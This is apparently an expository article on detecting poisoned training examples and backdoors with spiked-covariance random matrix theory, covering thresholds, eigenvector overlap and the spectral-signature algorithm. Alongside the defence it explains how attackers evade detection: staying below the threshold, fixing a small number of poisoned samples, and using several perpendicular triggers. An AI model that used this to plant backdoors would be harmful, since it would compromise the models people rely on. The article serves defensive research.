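# Spiked-covariance theory and the spectral detection of poisoned training data and backdoors

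## Data poisoning, backdoors and the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine learning model trained on them misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, the model has a backdoor. Spectral detection is a family of methods for finding the poisoned examples. Examples with something in common increase the data's variance along one direction, which may produce one unusually large eigenvalue in the covariance matrix. Whether it does depends on how many poisoned examples there are, how far they lie from the rest, and how much noise surrounds them. Spiked-covariance theory, a branch of random matrix theory, describes this dependence exactly.

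### Poisoned data and the defender's position

The earliest poisoning attack known to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Many early attacks simply reduced a model's accuracy, which an operator can usually notice. Backdoors came later. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class.

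*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the patch is a single pixel. The training data are CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. An attacker takes 250 pictures of trucks, sets the same pixel in each to the same colour, labels the pictures "deer" and adds them to the training set. The trained network classifies 92% of ordinary test images correctly, about the same as a network trained on clean data. But when a test image contains the pixel, the network classifies it as "deer" 89% of the time. The pixel is the trigger, deer is the target class, and 89% is the attack success rate.

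Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that the usual quality check, accuracy on held-out data, cannot reveal a backdoor because those data do not contain the trigger. They give the example of a driving system that could read a stop sign as a speed limit once someone has stuck a note on it. An attacker could plausibly get access to the training data, since many public data sets rely on volunteers or on data scraped from the web.

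Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, set out the threat model that Hayase and colleagues also adopt. The attacker can tamper with the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but does not run the training. The attacker wants the network to assign triggered inputs to the target class without changing its accuracy on other inputs. The defender runs the training and can see all the examples, labels and internal activations, but has no indication of which examples are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues also assume that the defender has no trusted clean set for comparison and must identify the target class.

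Someone looking through the deer pictures would spot the trucks, but checking by eye is impractical for large data sets. It also fails against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned image still looks like a plausible member of its labeled class. Researchers are therefore interested in a statistical test.

### A displaced group in a cloud of points

Tran and colleagues found that the test works poorly on raw images. The signal in the pixels was too weak, because photographs differ from one another in so many ways that one altered pixel makes little difference. They had more success with representations. A representation is the vector of activations that one hidden layer produces for an input, and it has 4,096 entries in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues. Training pushes the network to amplify the trigger from layer to layer, because the trigger alone determines the label.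 *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, gives the same explanation: as the model learns the trigger, the poisoned examples come to resemble one another more than they resemble the clean members of their class.

The defender therefore takes one class at a time and treats its examples as a cloud of points. The deer class has 5,250 points in 4,096 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the idea.

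Suppose that 90% of the points are clean and scatter around the origin with variance 1 in every direction. The other 10% are poisoned and scatter just as widely around the point (3, 4). The shift Δ is the difference between the two group means, and here its length is 5. The poisoned fraction ε is 0.1. (Hayase and colleagues divide by the clean count instead of the total, so their 250 poisoned images are 5% rather than 4.8%.) The mean of the whole cloud is (0.3, 0.4), so the poison has barely moved it from the origin.

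The covariance matrix has changed much more. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries are covariances, which measure how much two coordinates rise and fall together. For the clean points alone, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0. For the full cloud, the variances are 1.81 and 2.44, and the covariance is 1.08.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Multiplying the vector (0.6, 0.8) by the covariance matrix of the full cloud gives (1.95, 2.6), which is 3.25 times the original vector, so (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.25. The top eigenvector of a covariance matrix is the direction in which the cloud varies most, and the top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Here the top eigenvector points exactly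 along the shift. The eigenvalue at right angles to the shift is still 1, because the displaced group adds no variance in that direction.

The arithmetic behind the 3.25 is short. The clean group sits at a distance ε‖Δ‖ from the overall mean, and the poisoned group sits (1−ε)‖Δ‖ away on the other side. Squaring both distances and weighting them by group size gives

(1−ε)·ε²‖Δ‖² + ε·(1−ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

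Tran and colleagues show more generally that the covariance matrix of the mixture is the weighted average of the two groups' own covariance matrices plus ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ. The extra term adds variance only along the shift Δ. If clean data have the same variance σ² in all directions, the spike strength ℓ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² measures how much variance the poison adds relative to the noise. In the example, ℓ is 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25.

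Once the defender has the top eigenvector, they compute an outlier score for each example by subtracting the mean, projecting the result onto the eigenvector and squaring. In the example, a clean point scores 1.25 on average and a poisoned point 21.25, so sorting by score puts nearly all the poison at the top. Squaring matters because the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the poisoned group may fall on either side. The spectral-signature defence of Tran and colleagues computes this score within each class, removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

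In practice, the defender doesn't need to build the covariance matrix. They can stack the centred representations as the rows of an n × d matrix, where n is the number of examples and d the dimension, and compute its singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The axes on the d-dimensional side (the right singular vectors) are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the squared stretch factors, divided by n, are its eigenvalues. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Principal Component Analysis in High Dimensions and the Spike Model*, building the covariance matrix and finding its eigenvectors takes on the order of nd² or d³ operations, whichever is larger, while computing only the leading components takes on the order of nd operations for each.

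By the formula for ℓ, a smaller ε also helps an attacker avoid spectral detection, and recent evidence suggests that attacks can succeed with a very small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the number of planted examples stays fixed while the clean data grow, ε shrinks, and for a given shift the spike shrinks with it.

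### What noise alone produces

When Tran and colleagues added triggered pictures of planes to the bird class, the largest singular value of the class's centred representations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. They could make this comparison because they also had the clean set. A real defender has only the 1,613, with no clean value to compare it with, and so needs to know how large an eigenvalue can get in clean data.

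With thousands of points in two dimensions, the sample covariance matrix will be very close to the true one, and an eigenvalue of 3.25 stands out where 1 is normal. Statistics textbooks traditionally assume this situation, with the dimension d fixed and the number of points n growing. If d is comparable to n, the sample matrix no longer converges to the true one. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) gives the example of ten observations of ten independent Gaussian variables, all with variance 1. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but the sample eigenvalues range from 0.003 to 3.07.

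The reason is that the top eigenvector is chosen after the sample is drawn, as the direction in which that sample varies most. Along any one direction chosen beforehand, the sample variance would be close to 1, but a high-dimensional space has so many directions that the sample variance along some of them will be well above 1 by chance.

In 1967, Marchenko and Pastur derived the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues as d and n grow with the aspect ratio γ = d/n held constant. If the data are independent noise of variance 1, the eigenvalues fill a continuous band from (1−√γ)² to (1+√γ)². This band is called the bulk, and its upper end is called the edge. When γ is above 1, there are also d − n eigenvalues equal to zero, because n points span at most n dimensions. For noise of variance σ², both ends of the band are multiplied by σ².

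When γ = 0.5, as with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 examples, √γ is about 0.707, so the band runs from 0.293² to 1.707², or 0.086 to 2.914. Data with a true variance of 1 in every direction will therefore have a sample variance of nearly 3 in one direction and less than 0.1 in another. Collecting more examples does not narrow the band if the dimension grows in proportion. However, Baik and Silverstein (2004) recount in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* that the largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to the upper edge of the band.

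For the deer class, γ is 4,096/5,250, or about 0.78, and the edge lies at roughly 3.55. A sample eigenvalue of 3.25, which was decisive in the two-dimensional cloud, would not be evidence of anything here. This calculation assumes that clean representations vary equally in all directions, and real ones are far from that. Hayase and colleagues found that the poison often lies in directions where the clean data vary little, while ordinary variation among clean examples dominates the top eigenvector. The equal-variance case is still the right place to begin, because the later corrections work by bringing the data back to it.

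### One eigenvalue outside the band

Johnstone had 162 recordings of one speech sound, each measured at 256 points. Most of the eigenvalues fell within the band predicted for pure noise, but three were plainly too large, and several more may have been. To study such data, he proposed what he called a "spiked" covariance model, in which all the true variances are equal except for a small, fixed number of larger ones, which represent structure beyond the noise.

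A poisoned class has a covariance matrix of this form, with one spike along the shift. Its distribution differs from Johnstone's, since his data are Gaussian and a poisoned class is a mixture of two groups, but spectral detectors start from the covariance matrix. The defender looks for an eigenvalue above the edge of the noise band, then uses its eigenvector to pick out suspect examples.

A spike in the true covariance does not always produce a sample eigenvalue outside the band. The MIT lecture notes show two simulations with d = 500 and n = 1,000. With a spike of strength 1.5, one eigenvalue lies clearly outside the band. With a spike of strength 0.5, the histogram looks the same as it does for pure noise, even though the true variance along the spike is 50% larger than in any other direction. The critical strength, known as the BBP threshold, is √γ in this model. Johnstone and Paul (2018)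 state in *PCA in High Dimensions* that, in the limit, the largest sample eigenvalue cannot be used to detect a spike below the threshold. Checking the top eigenvalue would therefore miss an attacker who keeps the spike below it.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about spectral detection rest on different kinds of evidence. Limit theorems, such as those of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) in *Phase Transition of the Largest Eigenvalue for Nonnull Complex Sample Covariance Matrices*, locate the threshold exactly, but for idealised data whose size tends to infinity. Worst-case guarantees hold whatever points the adversary plants, but usually have drawbacks. For example, Hayase and colleagues borrow a guarantee for estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian data under attack that needs on the order of d²/ε² samples. With d = 4,096, d² alone is more than sixteen million, while the deer class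 has about five thousand examples. Hardness results identify what no fast algorithm can be expected to do, often by a reduction, which shows that a better detector would also solve a problem researchers believe to be intractable. These results depend on that belief. In planted-poison experiments, researchers insert the bad examples themselves, so they can count exactly how many a detector catches, but only for the attacks they thought to try. Later evaluations test a detector on attacks and data that its designers did not choose, and the detector can perform poorly. NIST cites work by Severi and colleagues in which spectral signatures were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

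## Asymptotic theorems on when poisoned data produce a separate eigenvalue

Asymptotic theorems give the exact distance at which a poisoned group starts to produce an eigenvalue outside the noise band. They assume idealised data and let the dimension d and the number of examples n grow in proportion. For the deer class with its 250 planted trucks, the distance is about 4.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean data in any one direction.

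### The covariance of a mixture

Suppose a fraction 1−ε of the examples are clean, with mean μ and covariance Σ_clean, and a fraction ε are poisoned, with mean μ+Δ and covariance Σ_poison. The mean of the whole set is μ+εΔ.

A clean example x deviates from the overall mean by (x−μ) − εΔ. The covariance matrix is the average of each deviation multiplied by its own transpose. Multiplying out gives two squared terms and two cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero because x−μ does. The clean group therefore contributes Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ. A poisoned example deviates by its own scatter plus (1−ε)Δ, so the poisoned group contributes Σ_poison + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives

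Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where the coefficient ε(1−ε) arises as it did in the two-dimensional cloud.

This is pure algebra, and it also holds exactly for a finite sample if the means and covariances are the sample's own. Measurements by Tran and colleagues allow a check on the size of the last term. When they added triggered planes to the bird class, the mean representation moved by 6.19. This trigger needed 500 planted images to work, so ε was 1/11, and the planes' mean must have been 11 times 6.19, or about 68, from the birds' mean. The last term alone then requires a top singular value of at least 1,453, and they measured 1,613.

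If both groups have the same variance σ² in every direction, the formula reduces to

Σ = σ²(I + ℓuuᵀ), with ℓ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ²,

where I is the identity matrix and u is the unit vector along the shift. The matrix uuᵀ has rank one, meaning that it turns every vector into a multiple of u (and anything perpendicular to u into zero). So one true eigenvalue is σ²(1+ℓ) and the other d−1 are σ². This is Johnstone's spiked model with a single spike.

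Assuming equal variances is a simplification, because poisoned examples tend to resemble one another more than clean ones do, but this hardly matters at small ε. Even if all 250 poisoned deer examples had identical representations, so that only the 5,000 clean examples contributed noise, the upper edge of the band would fall only from 3.55σ² to 3.46σ². Clean data whose variance differs between directions are a bigger problem and need the corrections described later.

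### The threshold and the position of the outlier

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved the threshold for complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions. With one spike, their result is that the top sample eigenvalue converges to

- σ²(1+√γ)², the edge of the band, if ℓ ≤ √γ
- σ²(1+ℓ)(1+γ/ℓ), a point above the edge, if ℓ > √γ.

(What they call γ is 1/√γ in the notation used here.)

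Network activations are real numbers, so the complex case does not cover them. Baik and colleagues conjectured that the threshold would be the same for real data, and Baik and Silverstein proved it. Their theorem holds for any ratio of dimensions to examples and does not need Gaussian data, but it requires each data vector to be a linear transformation of a vector whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with a finite fourth moment. They ran simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 examples, in which two true variances were 3 and 4 and nearly all the rest were 1. The predicted outlying eigenvalues were 3.75 and 4.667. The observed ones were 3.757 and 4.666 when the entries were randomly +1 or −1, and 3.784 and 4.591 when they were Gaussian.

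A class made up of two groups doesn't quite fit that condition either, since which group an example belongs to is not a linear transformation of independent noise. *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations of Large Rectangular Random Matrices* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) studies a model that fits this case, in which the data matrix is noise plus a fixed matrix of low rank. In a poisoned class, each clean example is displaced from the overall mean by −εΔ and each poisoned example by (1−ε)Δ. These displacements are all multiples of Δ, so they form a matrix of rank one, and everything else is noise. For Gaussian noise, the paper's formula gives the same threshold and outlier position as above.

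The position formula puts the outlier at 1+γ/ℓ times the true variance along the spike, so a defender can't read the strength of the poison directly off the eigenvalue. It also puts the outlier σ²(ℓ−√γ)²/ℓ above the edge of the band. Because ℓ−√γ is squared, the outlier will be barely above the band when ℓ has only just passed the threshold √γ.

### Why weaker spikes disappear

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came from a detail of their computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation for it. They did offer a heuristic argument based on a model of random paths.

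Roughly speaking, a real shift of 4σ does not stand out because the means of two groups of clean examples can be that far apart by chance. Among 5,250 clean deer-class examples, the mean of a random 250 will differ slightly from the mean of the other 5,000 in each of the 4,096 dimensions. Each difference has a variance of only σ²(1/250 + 1/5,000), but the squares add up to about 17.2σ², so the two means are typically about 4.1σ apart. The top eigenvector is fitted to the sample, so it can reflect chance differences much larger than those between random groups.

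Wang, Wu and Fan (2024) note in *Nonlinear Spiked Covariance Matrices and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* that proofs for the standard model commonly begin by separating the spiked direction from the rest. To find the exact threshold this way, we set σ = 1 and rotate the axes so that the first lies along the shift. The first coordinate then has variance 1+ℓ, and the others are pure noise. In an infinite sample, the first coordinate would have no covariance with the others. In a finite sample, it has a small chance covariance with each of them, typically of size √((1+ℓ)/n). There are about d of these covariances, so their squares add up to roughly (1+ℓ)γ, which does not shrink as the data grow.

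The top eigenvector can therefore gain variance by tilting away from the shift, towards noise that happens to vary with it. Working out the gain shows that any eigenvalue λ above the band must satisfy

λ = (1+ℓ)(1+g(λ)),

where g(λ) is γ times the average of x/(λ−x) over the noise eigenvalues x in the band. As λ moves up from the edge, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. The two sides can meet only if the right side is the larger one at the edge itself. There λ = (1+√γ)² and g = √γ, so the condition is

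(1+ℓ)(1+√γ) > (1+√γ)²,

or ℓ > √γ. If it holds, the solution is λ = (1+ℓ)(1+γ/ℓ). If it fails, the equation has no solution above the band and the top eigenvalue stays at the edge.

This also explains how a fairly modest spike can produce a separate eigenvalue. In the deer class, a spike at the threshold has a true variance of only 1.88, well inside a band that reaches 3.55. The top eigenvector's tilt towards correlated noise adds the remaining variance. The tilt also makes that eigenvector partly noise, so a separate eigenvalue does not guarantee an accurate direction.

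The calculation uses only the variance of the first coordinate and that coordinate's independence from the noise in the others, so the first coordinate need not be Gaussian. The calculation therefore still applies when poisoning makes the distribution along the shift bimodal, but not when the noise depends on group membership.

### The deer class worked through

With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned examples, ε is 0.0476 and ε(1−ε) is 0.0454. The aspect ratio γ is still 0.780, so the threshold √γ is 0.883. Setting 0.0454‖Δ‖²/σ² equal to 0.883 gives ‖Δ‖² = 19.5σ², so the critical shift ‖Δ‖ is about 4.4σ.

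The position of the top eigenvalue then depends on the shift as follows.

| Shift | Spike strength ℓ | Limit of the top eigenvalue, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 0.73 | 3.55 (the edge) |
| 5σ | 1.13 | 3.60 |
| 6σ | 1.63 | 3.89 |
| 8σ | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| 10σ | 4.54 | 6.49 |

A shift of 5σ passes the threshold, but the eigenvalue is only 0.055 above the edge. In one of Baik and Silverstein's simulations, the top eigenvalue differed from its limit by more than that, so a defender also needs to know how much the largest eigenvalue fluctuates. In practice, the theorem isn't much help unless the poison is some way past the threshold.

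In 4,096 dimensions, a clean example typically lies √4,096 = 64 standard deviations from the clean mean, so the critical shift of 4.4σ does not place a poisoned example unusually far away. It can be detected because all 250 poisoned examples are shifted in the same direction.

For m poisoned examples in a set of n, the general formula for the critical shift is

σ(dn)^(1/4) / √(m(1−ε)).

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Dimension | Critical shift |
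|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 4,096 | 9.6σ |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4,096 | 4.4σ |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4,096 | 3.2σ |
| 5,000 | 250 | 256 | 2.2σ |
| 50,000 | 250 | 4,096 | 7.6σ |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 4,096 | 2.5σ |

The number of poisoned examples has the strongest effect on the critical shift. Cutting that number to a quarter roughly doubles the critical shift, as does increasing the dimension sixteenfold.

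More data help the defender if the attacker poisons a fixed fraction of them, because the critical shift then falls in proportion to n^(−1/4). If the attacker instead poisons a fixed number of examples, such as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues, extra clean data raise the critical shift in proportion to n^(1/4), because they dilute the poison faster than they narrow the noise band.

Reducing the dimension lowers the detection threshold, as the table shows, but it helps a defender only if enough of the shift remains. Projecting 4,096 dimensions onto 256 random ones keeps about a sixteenth of the squared shift, while the squared shift needed for detection falls only by a factor of four. Random projection therefore makes detection harder, and the defender needs some way of choosing directions in which the poison is likely to be.

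### Several triggers

An attacker could use several triggers, each moving its own group of poisoned examples in its own direction. If there are K groups of equal size, and their shifts are perpendicular and equally long, the covariance matrix has K spikes instead of one, each with strength about ℓ/K.

In the theorems of Baik and Silverstein and of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, each spike produces a separate eigenvalue only if its own strength exceeds the threshold, regardless of how strong the other spikes are. The position of that eigenvalue also depends only on that spike's strength.

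In the deer class, one group of 250 examples with a shift of 6σ has a strength of 1.63 and produces an eigenvalue of 3.89. Splitting the same 250 examples into two equal groups with perpendicular shifts, also of 6σ, gives strengths of 0.82 and 0.86. Both are just below the threshold of 0.883, so in the limit no eigenvalue leaves the band. With K groups, the shift must be √K times as long as with one group for every spike to produce a separate eigenvalue. For five groups that is nearly 10σ.

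The attacker gains less if the shifts are not perpendicular. At an angle of 60 degrees, the two strengths become 1.22 and 0.43, and the first passes the threshold. If the shifts point in opposite directions, the two groups lie on one line through the clean mean and produce a single spike of strength 1.71. This spike is slightly stronger than with one trigger, even though the class mean does not move. Training pushes all the triggered examples towards the same label, so their shifts probably have something in common, but the theorems take the shifts as given.

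These results assume a fixed number of spikes. Péché, in *The Largest Eigenvalue of Small Rank Perturbations of Hermitian Random Matrices*, lets the number grow. She studies a slightly different model, in which a low-rank matrix is added to a Hermitian noise matrix, but it has a similar threshold. When k equal spikes exceed the threshold, k eigenvalues leave the band together, even as k goes to infinity, provided k grows more slowly than the matrix size. By analogy, using many triggers should help an attacker hide only by weakening each spike.

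### Representations that are not Gaussian

The activations of a neural network are neither Gaussian nor linear transformations of independent entries. Gaussian calculations may still give the right eigenvalues if these depend only on the means and covariances of the activations, a property called universality.

Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as...*, prove a result of this kind for images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. Their proof uses the concentration of random vectors. A random vector is concentrated if every function of it that changes no faster than the vector itself stays close to its average, with deviations that do not grow with the dimension. Gaussian vectors are concentrated, and convolutions, pooling and the other usual layers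 preserve this property as long as they do not stretch distances too much. The representation of a GAN image is therefore concentrated too, because such layers compute it from Gaussian noise, first in the generator and then in the classifier.

For independent concentrated vectors from several classes, Seddik and colleagues show that the spectrum of the Gram matrix (the table of inner products between examples) depends in the limit only on the class means and covariances. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the uncentred covariance matrix, up to scaling. Pasting a fixed patch onto two images cannot increase the distance between them, so the argument should extend to triggered GAN images if the network is fixed.

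The theorem does not cover real photographs, so the evidence for them is experimental. The researchers took 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, computed their representations in three standard networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-201), and compared the spectra with those of Gaussian mixtures that had the same means and covariances. The spectra matched for both GAN images and real images from ImageNet. This is encouraging, but it is a comparison of plots for only three classes. Because the Gaussian mixtures were given the representations' own covariances, the experiment supports ignoring the shape of the distribution in the 4.4σ calculation, but not assuming equal variance in all directions.

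Universality of the spectrum may not carry over to the later step of picking out individual examples. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) reviews how widely universality holds for covariance spectra, but mainly covers the failure of Gaussian predictions in classifying points from a mixture.

Even the spectrum is not always universal. El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of Measure and Spectra of Random Matrices*, notes that under the standard models all the data vectors have almost the same length and are almost perpendicular. Elliptical data, in which each example is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale, break the first condition, and the Marchenko–Pastur band is then wrong. For example, if a dataset has the dimensions of the deer class, and half its examples have a variance of 0.5 in every direction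 while the other half have 1.5, the average variance is still 1, but solving the corrected equations puts the edge at about 4.10 instead of 3.55. A defender who used the usual formula would raise an alarm over clean data. El Karoui recommends plotting histograms of the lengths and angles before relying on these results, which takes almost no effort.

### A network trained on the data it is used to inspect

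All these theorems assume that the noise is independent of which examples belong to which group. This assumption may fail because the defender computes representations with a network trained on the same poisoned examples.

Wang and colleagues come closest to dealing with this. They prove that, under a concentration condition, the threshold and outlier positions of the linear spiked model also hold for data whose features depend on one another nonlinearly. They then follow a spike through a network with random weights that are independent of the data. At each layer the spike must pass a new threshold or vanish into the band, so the number of spikes from the input cannot grow with depth, and their eigenvectors match the true groups less closely at each layer. In simulations, after 50 steps of gradient descent, the match could instead improve from layer to layer. This fits Tran and colleagues'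 finding that a trigger too weak to detect in the pixels was detectable in a trained network's representations.

Wang and colleagues' theorem for trained weights is much narrower. It covers a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs after a fixed number of gradient steps on the first layer only. It also describes the representations of fresh test data, but a defender looking for poison has to inspect the training data.

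Wang and colleagues also find that, for some activation functions, a network can produce separate eigenvalues even when its input has no spike, which could cause false alarms. They exclude these eigenvalues with an assumption that holds for odd functions such as tanh. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, is not odd.

The formula for the covariance of a mixture still holds after training, because it is an algebraic identity for any set of vectors, but the prediction for the noise does not. The derivation of the threshold relied on chance covariances of order 1/√n between group membership and each noise coordinate. A trained network may have tied accidental features of its training examples to their labels, which would make these covariances larger. Memorising the poisoned examples might therefore make them easier to separate in the training set than the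 theory predicts. But the network could also memorise unusual clean examples, which might produce outliers of their own. It is hard to say in general which effect would be stronger.

Training the network on half of the data and inspecting the other half avoids this problem. The held-out examples are independent of the trained weights, so the theorems for fixed networks apply again. However, each half of the deer class has only 2,625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, which raises the critical shift from 4.4σ to 5.2σ. The network would also be trained on only half as many triggered examples, so it may learn a smaller shift.

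## Asymptotic theorems on how well the top eigenvector finds poisoned examples

In the limit, a shift of more than 4.4σ gives the deer class an eigenvalue outside the noise band. Spectral-signature detection uses the top eigenvector to choose which of the 5,250 examples to delete, but this eigenvector always points partly towards noise. Further theorems give the size of this error, and from it the number of poisoned examples the method should catch. If the defender deletes 375 examples, they should include about 18 of the 250 poisoned ones when the shift is below the threshold, 152 at 5σ and 239 at 6σ.

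### The spectral-signature algorithm

The algorithm of Tran and colleagues takes a training set, a network to train and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. They call this bound ε, but it is a count, not a fraction. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take one class and compute the representation of each of its examples at a chosen hidden layer.
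3. Centre the representations and find the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
4. Compute each example's outlier score, its squared projection onto that eigenvector.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the bound.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from random initial weights on what is left.

Tran and colleagues mostly used the second-to-last residual unit of a ResNet, because that layer let them remove the most poison on average. The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that score higher than some poisoned ones.

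With a bound of 250, the algorithm deletes 375 examples from each class without testing whether the class contains any poison. On CIFAR-10, the defender therefore loses 3,375 clean examples from the nine unpoisoned classes, nearly 7% of the training set, plus any clean examples deleted from the poisoned deer class.

Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of the representation and its projection onto a random direction. The equal-variance model explains why neither separated the groups well. A shift of 6σ raises an example's average squared distance from the mean by only about a third of that squared distance's standard deviation. The shift contributes all 6σ along its own direction, but typically only 6σ/√4,096, or less than 0.1σ, along a random one. A filter can therefore do well only if its direction is close to that of the shift.

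### The angle between the eigenvector and the shift

The overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the top sample eigenvector and the true shift direction. In the limit it equals

(1−γ/ℓ²)/(1+γ/ℓ)

when ℓ is above √γ, and zero otherwise. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, described this as a "phase transition" of the eigenvectors. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits versions of the formula to Paul, to Nadler, and to Johnstone and Lu. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi obtained it for their low-rank model, the one that fits a poisoned class.

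The formula follows from the same calculation as the position of the outlying eigenvalue. As in that calculation, σ = 1 and the first axis lies along the shift. If the other axes are chosen so that the noise coordinates have no sample covariance with one another, the sample covariance matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and in its first row and column. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) uses the fact that the eigenvectors of such "arrowhead" matrices have a simple closed form. If λ is the top eigenvalue, and a noise axis has sample variance x and a chance covariance b with the first coordinate, then the top eigenvector's component along that axis is b/(λ−x) times its component along the shift.

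The squared covariance b² is about (1+ℓ)x/n. Adding up the squared components over all the noise axes gives the squared tangent of the angle:

tan²θ = (1+ℓ) × γ × the average of x/(λ−x)².

The factor after (1+ℓ) is −g′(λ), where g is the function that determined the outlier's position. Since g(λ) = γ/ℓ when λ = (1+ℓ)(1+γ/ℓ), differentiating both with respect to ℓ gives g′(λ) = −γ/(ℓ²−γ). So

tan²θ = γ(1+ℓ)/(ℓ²−γ),

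and 1/(1+tan²θ) is the overlap formula.

The top eigenvector estimates the direction poorly near the threshold because some of the denominators λ−x become very small. As ℓ falls towards √γ, the outlier λ moves down to the edge of the band, where some noise axes have x very close to λ. The eigenvector tilts strongly towards those axes, and tan θ becomes infinite at the threshold. For a very strong spike, tan²θ is about γ/ℓ, so the angle shrinks towards zero as ℓ grows.

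In the deer class, a shift of 5σ gives an overlap of 0.23, or an angle of 61 degrees. At 6σ, the overlap is 0.48 and the angle is 46 degrees. Even at 10σ, where the eigenvalue is far outside the band, the eigenvector is 25 degrees off.

*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* points out that real data sets, being finite, have no sharp threshold. The chance of losing the direction grows with the noise. At 4σ the top eigenvector of a real deer class would probably still overlap slightly with the shift, though the overlap is zero in the limit.

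### From the angle to the scores

Suppose the defender scores a new example that played no part in computing the eigenvector. Its noise is independent of the eigenvector, so its projection has a standard deviation of σ. Along the eigenvector, the means of the two groups differ by ‖Δ‖ times the cosine of the angle. The separation between them, in standard deviations, is therefore

‖Δ‖√overlap/σ.

At a shift of 6σ this is 6 × √0.479, or 4.15.

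However, the algorithm scores the same examples it used to find the eigenvector, and each of them has pulled the eigenvector slightly towards itself. The singular value decomposition can account for this. Its top right singular vector is the eigenvector, with one entry per dimension, and its top left singular vector has one entry per example. The projection of example i onto the eigenvector is exactly the top singular value times entry i of the left vector. The outlier scores are therefore the squared entries of the left vector, up to a constant factor that does not affect the ranking.

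Without noise, the sample-side vector would have only two different entries, −ε/√(nε(1−ε)) for clean examples and (1−ε)/√(nε(1−ε)) for poisoned ones. In the deer class these are −0.003 and 0.062. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that the squared cosine between the actual vector and this noiseless one converges to

ζ = (ℓ²−γ)/(ℓ(ℓ+1))

above the threshold and to zero below it. The overlap on the feature side can be written as (ℓ²−γ)/(ℓ(ℓ+γ)), so the two formulas differ only in having 1 or γ in the last bracket. They give the same number only when there are as many dimensions as examples. At 6σ, ζ is 0.44.

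Predicting how many poisoned examples score highly requires the distribution of the vector's individual entries, whereas a squared cosine describes only the vector as a whole. In *Asymptotic Gaussian Fluctuations of Eigenvectors in Spectral Clustering*, Lebeau, Chatelain and Couillet (2024) proved that each entry is approximately Gaussian, with a mean of √ζ times the noiseless entry and a variance of (1−ζ)/n, and that any finite set of entries is independent in the limit. The proof relies on the fact that Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, including rotations that leave the signal in place. The part of the singular vector that is not signal must therefore point in a uniformly random direction, and single coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to Gaussian. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, 2,000 dimensions and three classes,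 the entries matched the predicted Gaussian distributions.

The difference between the group means on the sample side is √ζ/√(nε(1−ε)). Dividing by the standard deviation √((1−ζ)/n) gives a squared separation of

ζ/((1−ζ)ε(1−ε)).

This equals ‖Δ‖² × overlap/σ², because ζ/(1−ζ) = (ℓ²−γ)/(ℓ+γ), which is ℓ times the feature-side overlap, and ℓ/(ε(1−ε)) = ‖Δ‖²/σ². The separation is therefore the same as for new examples.

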